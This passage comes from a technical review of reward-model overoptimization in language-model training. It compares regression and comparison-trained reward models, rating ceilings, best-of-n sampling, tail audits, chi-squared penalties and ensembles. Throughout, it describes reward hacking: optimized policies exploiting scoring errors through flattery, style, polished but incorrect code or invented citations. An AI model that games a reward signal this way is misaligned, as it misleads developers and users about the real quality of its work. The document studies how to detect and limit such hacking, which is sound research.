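Researchers have more experience with regression in engineering and science, where they fit a model to a fixed set of measured designs and search for the design with the highest prediction. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) cites earlier findings that models fitted by squared error often predict poorly outside their training data. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (2024) warns that a naive search can return designs that are predicted to be optimal but perform badly. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the data often contain few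 examples from the region where the best designs lie. The failures may be more severe than in language models, because these searches can move freely among possible designs, while best-of-n chooses only among responses that a language model has produced.

A direct test would need few changes to Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold model already gives every response a numerical score. Researchers could train one reward model on those scores by squared error and another on comparisons of the same responses, then optimize equally hard against both.

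## Would training on comparisons instead of ratings avoid the problem?

Training on comparisons removes the ceiling that a rating scale puts on scores, so a reward model can learn to separate excellent responses from very good ones. The highest scores are still not trustworthy, because comparison data contain as few rare responses as rating data do and provide little information about the exact size of large gaps between scores.

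### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most comparison-trained reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score s, and the chance that annotators prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' choice. If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The size of its derivative, $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, measures how strongly training on a pair pushes the two scores apart.

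| Lead of the preferred response (Δ) | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With squared error, the pull is proportional to the size of the miss, so a miss of three points pulls three times as hard as a miss of one. In the Bradley–Terry model, even a badly misordered pair pulls only twice as hard as a tie. Squared error therefore corrects a badly overrated response more forcefully, but it is also more affected by a careless rating.

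At the other end of the table, the loss is nearly flat. Raising a lead from 3 to 6 lowers the loss by less than 0.05, so the data hardly distinguish the two values. Estimating one response's lead over another with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons of the pair if the true lead is 0, about 90 if it is 3, 1,600 if it is 6 and 88,000 if it is 10. Sriraman and Block note that the data a Bradley–Terry fit needs can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If the noise in ratings has a standard deviation of 1, eight ratings of each response give a standard error of 0.5 for any gap that fits on the scale.

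If ten annotators all prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is infinite, and any lead above about 1 is compatible with their choices. The lead the model learns then depends on the length of training and the strength of regularization. The size of the lead doesn't affect best-of-n, but it does change the KL-penalized optimum. At β = 1, a lead of 3 multiplies A's odds against B by 20, and a lead of 6 multiplies them by 403.

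A large lead also doesn't mean a large difference in quality. If two essays are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone prefers the clean one, so its lead should be large.

Comparison scores have no fixed zero, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Their regression models mostly predicted scores between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings. A developer can therefore check whether a regression model's calibration curve lies on the diagonal, but can only check whether a comparison-trained model's curve keeps rising.

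### Rating ceilings

Suppose four responses have true qualities of 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the rating scale stops at 5. Raters perceive each response's quality with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 and enter a 5 whenever their impression is above 5. If annotators with the same noise compare two neighbouring responses instead, they pick the better one 92% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 2.5.

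| Response | True quality | Average rating | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 2.99 | 0 |
| Very good | 5 | 4.60 | 2.5 |
| Excellent | 7 | 4.99 | 4.9 |
| Outstanding | 9 | 5.00 | 7.4 |

A regression model that learned these averages perfectly would score the outstanding response only 0.01 points above the excellent one. If it also overrated flattery by 0.05 points, a flattering excellent response would beat an outstanding one without flattery. The ceiling lets tiny errors change the ranking of the best responses, though it doesn't make terrible responses score highly.

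Real datasets have ceilings like this. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4. MetricX's training data have one too. Every flawless translation scores 0, so annotators can't record that one reads better than another.

To measure how often people prefer one of two equally rated responses, Wang and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of HelpSteer2 responses that raters had already scored. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences concern style. Annotators could not declare a tie between two valid responses, and their instructions told them to choose the shorter one if the two were otherwise equal.

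Comparisons can separate the best responses from one another only if annotators compare them directly. If 1% of responses are excellent and 0.1% are outstanding, only one random pair in 50,000 contains one of each, and Wang and colleagues had 6,766 training pairs. Comparing each kind with fair responses hardly helps, because both win almost every time. Developers would need to collect pairs of strong responses deliberately, as researchers did in the rubric experiments.

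Rare errors also add little to the average loss when a reward model is trained on comparisons. If one in 10,000 responses is of a certain kind, that kind appears in about one random pair in 5,000. If the reward model scores it 3 points ahead when it should be 3 points behind, the loss on each such pair is 3.05 instead of 0.05. This raises the average loss by only 0.0006, while random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69.

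### Experiments with matched data

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so they could test the two kinds of training fairly. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench. One of the benchmark's four categories, Chat-Hard, tests whether a model can tell great responses from good ones.

Two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss also use how strongly annotators preferred a response, on a scale from 1 to 3. One subtracts this strength from the preferred response's lead in reward, so the loss stays substantial until the lead exceeds the strength. The other multiplies the loss by the strength.

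| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, strength subtracted from the lead | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with multiplied loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best regression model was about as accurate as the best model trained only on comparisons. Regression did at least as well on Chat-Hard, so the rating ceiling did no visible harm there. The researchers picked each model's learning rate and checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so differences of about a point mean little.

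Using both ratings and comparisons worked best. When the second stage used pairs derived from the ratings instead of real comparisons, accuracy was 92.9, no better than with regression alone. The comparisons therefore contained information that the ratings lacked.

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 smaller language models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression scored higher on RewardBench with 37 of them, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. With Google's gemma-2-9b-it, for example, regression scored 88.1 and the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 72.3.

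Failed training probably explains much of this gap. Many of the comparison-trained models scored between 55 and 60, not far above the 50 expected from guessing, and the researchers report that these runs overfitted and were unstable. The regression models also had an advantage because the researchers used human comparisons to choose the weights for the models' five outputs. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows for stronger language models, which would fit the result at 70 billion parameters. But their largest gap, 28 points, was for Falcon3-10B, which produced one of their best regression models.

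Models trained on comparisons can also outperform those trained on ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained regression models on about 20,000 rated responses and Bradley–Terry models on 40,000 comparisons from another dataset. With a 2-billion-parameter model, regression scored 55.8 on RewardBench and Bradley–Terry scored 64.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.0 and 68.5. The amount and quality of the data seem to matter more than the choice of loss.

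### What happens under optimization?

As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that training one network jointly on comparisons and ratings worked best on prompts unlike the training data. When they tested prompts similar to the training data, the gold score again rose throughout reinforcement learning with joint training, but with comparisons alone it rose slowly and then fell.

GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 500 prompts and preferred the one from joint training to the one from comparisons alone on 75.7% of them, or 71.3% when both reward models had much more data. The benefit was less clear-cut with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter reward model. When trained only on comparisons, that model showed no clear overoptimization on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave higher gold scores.

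Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against two reward models, their best one and an older regression model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, Llama's score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with the newer reward model and fell to 49.3 with the older one. Both trained versions improved by about the same amount on another test, MT Bench. The older reward model started from a weaker language model and was trained without comparison data, so the type of loss may not explain the difference.

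Benchmark accuracy can't replace such tests. The reward model in the earlier example, which overrates one odd kind of response, would order 99.98% of random pairs correctly. A benchmark of RewardBench's size (2,985 pairs) would probably contain no responses of that kind. Yet the model does badly when it is used to pick the best of 10,000 draws. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category is more relevant than the others because it involves strong responses, but its pairs do not come from a search for high scores.

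### Is squared error the right yardstick?

Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is a poor measure of a reward model for best-of-n, because rescaling the scores changes the error but not which response is selected. They add that if annotators only compare responses, there may be no true numerical reward to measure error against.

One proposed alternative is pairwise error, ε, the probability that predicted and true reward disagree about which of two responses drawn from the base policy is better. A tie in only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. Best-of-n sampling makes any response at most n times as likely as under the base policy, so the pairwise error between the selected response and a random one from the base policy is at most nε.

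To bound the regret, they compare best-of-n with a good policy that makes each response $w^*$ times as likely as the base policy does. Regret here is the difference in win rate against the base policy. For any positive M, it is at most a constant times

$$(M+n)\,\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[\max(w^*-M,0)\bigr]+e^{-n/M}.$$

The first term covers errors in the reward model. The second is the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds M times the base probability, and the third covers the risk that n draws are too few to imitate the rest.

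In the earlier case, the base policy is right 20% of the time and the good policy is always right, so $w^*$ is 5 for correct answers and 0 for others. With M = 5, the second term is zero. If ε is 0.001, the expression is 0.38 at n = 5, 0.04 at n = 35 and 1.0 at n = 1,000, where it guarantees nothing.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no method based on sampling from the base policy and querying the reward model can guarantee a regret below a constant times the minimum over M of

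$$M\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[\max(w^*-M,0)\bigr].$$

This is the limit that best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches, up to a logarithmic factor.

Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-n still fails when n is too large. In the example with the odd kind of response, ε is about 0.00017, so at 1,000 draws nε allows the win rate to fall by 17 percentage points, about twice the actual fall.

Pairwise error also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Suppose a cautious medical answer deserves a rating of 4. A confident answer deserves a 4.5 in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% it recommends a dangerous dose and deserves a 1. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Annotators who can will prefer the confident answer in 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model puts it 1.4 points ahead. Regression puts the cautious answer first because the confident answer's average rating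 is only 3.8.

Squared error therefore remains useful where the size of a mistake matters. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small squared error limits the loss in average true reward, while a small pairwise error does not. Their objection about rescaling also applies more to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning with a fixed β, where doubling the scores changes the policy. For simple changes of scale, an easy fix is to rescale the scores to make the squared error as small as possible before reporting it. In the earlier Gaussian example, X and X/2 would then both have a mean squared error of 0.5.

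### Choosing at random from the top scores

To prevent the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M of the scores. Up to a constant factor, the regret in win rate is then at most

$$M\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[\max(w^*-M,0)\bigr]+\frac1n.$$

More draws can no longer weaken this guarantee, because no response becomes much more than M times as likely as before.

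With M = 100 and many draws, this rule picks from the top 1% of responses. In the running example, the odd kind makes up 1% of that group, so the rule selects it 1% of the time. The average true reward is about 2.6, compared with 0.78 for plain best-of-10,000.

This protection would reduce performance if the reward model were perfect. Best-of-10,000 would then achieve an average of 3.85, but the random choice from the top 1% would achieve only 2.67 because it ignores the order within that group. Developers also still have to choose M, and at M = 10,000 the top group would consist almost entirely of the odd kind. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

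### Predicting a distribution of ratings

Another option is to change what the reward model predicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. It still learns from comparisons. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

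$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{k}p_A(k)\,P(\text{rating of }B<k).$$

For example, suppose A gets a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3, while B gets a 4 or a 3 with equal probability. A's rating is then higher with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Unlike a single score, the distribution distinguishes a response that certainly deserves a 4 from one that is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 5. It can also represent annotators who split into two groups.

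Comparisons alone don't determine what a rating of 4 means, so the paper adds an optional training step that uses labels of good, normal or bad to move each response's probability into the matching part of the scale.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks other than RewardBench, and 68.9 with the quality labels. On RewardBench, the labels lowered accuracy from 91.3 to 88.9. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model averaged 64.3 on the other three benchmarks. It started from a different language model, so the new design may not account for the whole gain.

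The fixed scale brings back a ceiling. Training pushes preferred responses toward the top rating, so the best ones may bunch there, though their probabilities of getting that rating can still differ. The formula also has a flat region, like the Bradley–Terry loss. Moving some of A's probability from rating k to rating k + 1 helps only in proportion to B's probability of getting k. If B is clearly worse, that probability is nearly zero, so training on the comparison barely raises A's rating. As with Bradley–Terry, separating the best responses requires comparing them with each other.

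### Merging scores that differ too little

Some differences between high scores don't reflect any difference in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork, a reward model trained on comparisons, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is an equally correct answer. That was slightly less than it gave a player who won nothing that year. ArmoRM, the regression model, also scored Farah below that player.

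Even a reward model that never ranks a worse response above a better one can have this flaw. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the model adds or subtracts up to 0.4 points for style. Every correct answer scores at least 0.6 and every wrong one at most 0.4, so the model gets a perfect result on any benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones. But a policy can gain up to 0.8 points by changing the style of its correct answers. If style is easier to learn than correctness, training may improve style first.

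If responses scoring above 0.5 get a reward of 1 and those below get 0, style no longer affects the reward. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists whenever the noise is smaller than half the gap between quality levels. To find cutoffs in practice, they use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off and estimates its uncertainty from how much the scores vary. They then group responses whose scores are close relative to this uncertainty and give every response in a group the same reward.

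One experiment mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the raw scores improved style at the expense of following instructions, and training on the grouped scores largely prevented this. In a more realistic test with several existing reward models, policies trained on grouped scores were never significantly worse at instruction following and mathematics than those trained on raw scores, and were often much better.

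Grouping loses some real distinctions. On a benchmark that includes equally good answers, it made the reward models better at recognizing ties but slightly worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If an outstanding response scores only slightly above an excellent one, the two may get the same reward, as they can on a rating scale that stops at 5, and training then doesn't favor the better one.

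Whether merging the top scores helps depends on where the cutoffs fall. In the running example, a single cutoff at the 99th percentile would give the odd kind the same reward as the best ordinary responses, so best-of-n with random tie-breaking would work like Sriraman and Block's rule. But the odd kind has a predicted reward of 5, well above nearly everything else. If that score hardly varies under dropout, the odd kind gets its own top group, and the optimizer still selects it.

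## How can errors among top scores be detected and their damage limited?

Developers can detect errors among the top scores by getting trusted labels for the highest-scoring responses. To limit the damage, they can restrict how strongly the optimizer favors high scores or improve the reward model where its scores are highest. Most of these remedies reduce overrating, but several also make the system miss more excellent responses.

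### What average accuracy misses

Ranking accuracy on held-out data gives the top scores little weight, just as squared error does. The top 1% of responses appear in only about 2% of random pairs, so a reward model that ranked all of those pairs wrongly could still rank 98% of pairs correctly. Yet best-of-64 picks its response from the top 1% about 47% of the time.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can also be a poor guide to choosing a reward model for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgment, and the most accurate one did not produce the best policy. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a specially trained grader peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf grader was rated 542.

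### A tail audit, step by step

A tail audit measures the calibration curve where the optimizer uses it. True reward under best-of-n can fall only if that curve turns down somewhere, so the developer looks for the turn directly:

1. Draw many responses to each of several hundred prompts from the policy that will be optimized, ideally as many per prompt as the optimizer will draw.
2. Score them all with the reward model and rank them within each prompt.
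3. Get trusted labels for the highest-scoring responses and for some lower down. The labels have to come from people or an automatic checker, not from a similar reward model.
4. Average the labels at each rank over all prompts, and plot them against rank together with the predicted rewards.

If the curve of true reward flattens near the top, further draws waste computation, and if it turns down, they do harm. With a regression model, the gap between the two plotted curves also shows the size of the optimizer's curse.

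The rank at which the curve turns indicates how many draws are safe. Going from n draws to n + 1 changes the outcome only if the new response outscores the earlier ones. *Whether or Where?* shows that the effect of that draw depends mostly on the slope of the curve near rank n/(n + 1), so the effect of the hundredth draw depends mostly on the slope near the 99th percentile.

When an automatic checker can label everything, one pool of K responses is enough to estimate the result for every n up to K. Let $r_{(j)}$ be the true reward of the response with the j-th lowest score. Then the expected true reward of best-of-n is

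$$\hat V_n=\sum_{j=n}^{K}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\,r_{(j)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the j-th response has the highest score among n responses drawn at random from the pool. Suppose four responses, from lowest to highest score, have true rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 2. The formula gives an expected true reward of 2.75 for one draw, 3.17 for two, 2.75 for three and 2 for four, so two draws are best.

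### How many labels does it take?

Suppose a developer collects 100 labels from the top 1% of scores and another 100 from the next 1%. If labels within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14. A drop of half a point would be easy to detect.

The developer could draw 100 responses for each of 100 prompts and label the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt, which takes 200 labels. Labelling responses at random would take about 10,000 labels to get 100 in each group.

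But an error can be too rare for this audit to detect. In the running example, the odd kind of response makes up only 1% of the top 1%. A random sample of 100 responses from the top 1% would include none of the odd kind 37% of the time, and the odd kind lowers the group's average true reward by less than 0.04. A developer who plans to use best-of-10,000 should instead label the responses that best-of-10,000 selects. The odd kind makes up 63% of those, so a sample of ten would almost certainly include it.

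This reduces the number of labels needed but not the computation, because ten such selections require 100,000 responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, with a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters.

### An audit of 13 reward models

*Whether or Where?*, published in October 2026, applied such an audit to PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. PPE contains 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on five tasks whose answers a program can check. The study scored these responses with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, it measured how much more often the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were correct than the full set of 32.

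The top four were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top four compared with all 32 (points) | Best n | Loss at best-of-32 compared with best n (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
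| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

On these problems, best-of-32 with the regression model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward chose a correct program 7.6 percentage points less often than a single random draw. ArmoRM, the other regression model among the 13, had no bad tail on any task. Nemotron's ranking was close to chance throughout, so the result doesn't show that squared error damages the top scores in particular.

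The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had documentation, but less often contained examples or checks of their own output. The study didn't test whether polish caused the high scores.

The study tested the audit as a practical tool by splitting the prompts in half. If the top four responses did worse than average in one half, the study chose the best cap on n from that half and measured the result on the other. Otherwise it kept n at 32. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total, and a cap chosen this way clearly helped in nine of them.

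The audit predicted those nine well, with an AUC of 0.983. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped had a worse audit result than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Plain ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant. In these data, a developer could therefore have found the dangerous combinations with an ordinary accuracy test on the right task. A general benchmark might still miss them, because the same reward models had no bad tail on most other tasks.

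Ranking accuracy isn't always enough to detect errors among top scores. In one of the study's simulations, where the noise was larger for worse responses, a reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but true reward peaked at 32 draws and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations.

On the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, as did a softer rule that picks at random but favors high ranks. Over all 65 combinations, the cap gained 0.9 points and the softer rule 0.7. The cap therefore works, but it has no clear advantage over the softer rule.

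The audit was much worse at locating the best n when the decline was small. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored them. Accuracy showed no statistically significant decline, and estimates of the best n ranged from 6 to 68, depending on the method. When Tulu received the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at about four draws and had fallen by 6 points at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format didn't cause a significant decline, so the altered format may have caused the earlier one. An audit should therefore use the exact input format the optimizer will use.

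A test of the top scores should also use outputs from the same policy that the reward model will score in practice. The four programs Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B had written them, but 12.7 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku had.

An audit cannot show that best-of-n is safe when n exceeds the number of responses audited. If the curve is wrong only in the top fraction δ of responses, best-of-n changes by at most nδ times the range of rewards. An error in the top 0.01% therefore changes best-of-32 by at most 0.32% of the range. A test on 32 responses would almost certainly miss this error, but it could ruin best-of-10,000.

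### Penalizing poor coverage

Some optimizers stay safe for larger n by limiting how much they can raise the probability of any response. Sriraman and Block do this by choosing at random among the top-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning, a developer can let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm penalizes the coverage coefficient C.

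By the earlier bound of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, a low C limits the reward model's average error after optimization. The algorithm aims for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(C-1),$$

where C − 1 is also known as the χ² divergence (chi-squared). If w is the number of times more likely a response becomes, the objective equals the base-policy average of $w\hat r-\frac{\beta}{2}(w-1)^2$. The derivative with respect to w is $\hat r-\beta(w-1)$, and at the optimum it must be the same for every response that keeps a positive probability. This makes w a linear function of the predicted reward, not an exponential one as under a KL penalty:

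$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\Bigl(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr).$$

The threshold λ is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below it get a probability of zero.

In an example with three responses, an ordinary response has a base probability of 0.70, a good one 0.29 and an odd one 0.01. Their predicted rewards are 2, 3 and 5. The first two predictions are correct, but the odd response is worth 0. The average predicted reward is 2.32.

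With β = 0.5, the threshold is 2.32 − 0.5 = 1.82. Each response's weight is its score minus the threshold, divided by β, so scores of 2, 3 and 5 get weights of 0.36, 2.36 and 6.36. The odd response's probability therefore rises from 1% to 6.4%. With β = 0.25, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2.07, which is higher than the ordinary response's score of 2. That response gets zero weight, and the threshold for the other two becomes (0.29 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.25)/0.30 = 2.23.

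| Method | Ordinary | Good | Odd | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 29% | 1% | 2.27 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.5 | 25% | 68% | 6% | 2.56 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.25 | 0% | 89% | 11% | 2.67 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 1.14 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Best-of-7 | 8% | 85% | 7% | 2.71 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The two penalties measure different things, so comparing them at the same β isn't fair. With each at its own best β, the χ² penalty reaches a true reward of 2.72 and the KL penalty reaches 2.32. But best-of-7 reaches 2.71, so best-of-n with the right n is practically as good as the χ² penalty here. The χ² penalty also fails when β is 0.02 or below, because the optimal policy then always produces the odd response.

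In practice, the algorithm draws n responses, estimates λ from their scores, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β and enough draws, regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$, where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. This matches the lower limit for all methods, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Developers have to tune β because the right value depends on ε and $C^*$, which they don't know.

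Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with the algorithm at the best β they tried. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Mistral-7B.

| Reward model | GSM8K, χ² penalty | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, χ² penalty | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | +4 | −12 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemma-RM | +25 | +22 | +46 | +47 |
| Llama-RM | +57 | +58 | +130 | +133 |
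| ArmoRM | +53 | +64 | +91 | +102 |

The algorithm prevented the losses with the OpenAssistant model, the weakest of the four. With ArmoRM, whose top scores were mostly right on these tasks, its caution reduced the gains. The comparison with best-of-n also favors the algorithm, because the researchers tuned β but kept n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, best-of-n did about equally well, as their theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers.

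InferenceTimePessimism limits the damage from the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't correct underrated responses, because it leaves every score unchanged. It also gets a lower reward when a rare response really is excellent. If the odd response in the example were worth 5, best-of-1,000 would get 5, while the χ² penalty with β = 0.25 would get only 3.2.

### Adjusting caution to the scores

Since caution helps with some reward models and hurts with others, a natural idea is to decide for each prompt how cautious to be. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between exponential and linear weights according to how the top scores are distributed. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and give each response the weight

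$$w=\Bigl[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\Bigr]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here λ sets the strength of optimization and is not the earlier threshold. When α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as under a KL penalty. At α = 2 they are linear. If two responses have $\hat r/\lambda$ equal to 1 and 4, the second gets about 20 times the weight of the first with exponential weights, 4 times at α = 1.5 and 2.5 times at α = 2.

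To set α, the method looks at how closely the top scores crowd against the maximum of 1. It takes the K highest scores and averages the logarithm of the next score's gap from 1 divided by each score's gap from 1. This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails. If the top three scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 and the fourth is 0.90, the gaps are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10, and the estimate κ is 0.92. If the scores are 0.75, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, it is about 0.09. The method then sets

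$$\alpha=1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is usually the median estimate over all prompts. With $\kappa_0=0.1$, the first prompt gets α = 1.9 and the second about 1.5.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, while Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that the errors are sometimes enormous. Hsu and colleagues argue that aggressive weighting gains little and mostly adds risk when many responses have high scores, but is needed to select high-scoring responses at all when they are rare.

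They tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, a set of exam questions, using up to 1,024 draws. Where best-of-n peaked and then declined, Best-of-Tails mostly avoided the decline, and it was often more accurate than the linear weights. In other cases it only matched the better of the two. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

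These results are less convincing because the formula Hsu and colleagues give for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the threshold. Without it, the method can never favor one response over another by more than the ratio of their scores. In the three-response example, the method's true reward could not exceed 2.33, compared with 2.72 for the original version. If their code follows the formula, the missing threshold may explain why the linear weights stopped improving so early.

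A second, more basic problem is that the distribution of the scores doesn't show whether the top scores are correct. *Whether or Where?* used a related measure, the spread of the top scores, to predict where a cap on n would help. The predictions had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. The spread is a different statistic from the Hill estimate, but it has the same limitation.

Best-of-Tails needs no labels, so it is easy to try, but it adds settings that a developer has to tune. Hsu and colleagues warn that its estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be wrong when scores form several clusters. Like InferenceTimePessimism, Best-of-Tails can reduce the harm from overrated responses but can't make the reward model score underrated ones correctly.

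### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust high scores they disagree on. Coste and colleagues were the first to test this as a defense against overoptimization in language models. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a constant times the variance.

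Suppose the five models score one response 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1.5. The second response has the higher mean, 4.3 against 4.0. Ranking by the minimum score puts the first response ahead, 3.9 against 1.5. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts it ahead, at about 4.0 against 3.3.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or its variance-penalized score showed no overoptimization. Optimizing the mean lowered the gold score when labels were noisy, because one badly wrong member can still raise the mean.

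Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Later work found that ensemble members share many of their errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. The separately pretrained ensembles gave better results for the same KL divergence, presumably because their members made more varied mistakes. The paper concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

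Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding members has limited value. If each of J models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Bigr).$$

Averaging several reward models reduces only the part of the error that differs between them, and their disagreement measures only that part. If five models each have error variance σ² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of the averaged error is 0.68σ². Adding more models can't bring it below 0.6σ².

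Suppose all five models give a response a 4.5. The response may be worth 4.5, or it may be worth 1 and contain an invented citation that none of the models can detect. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside information or further assumptions.

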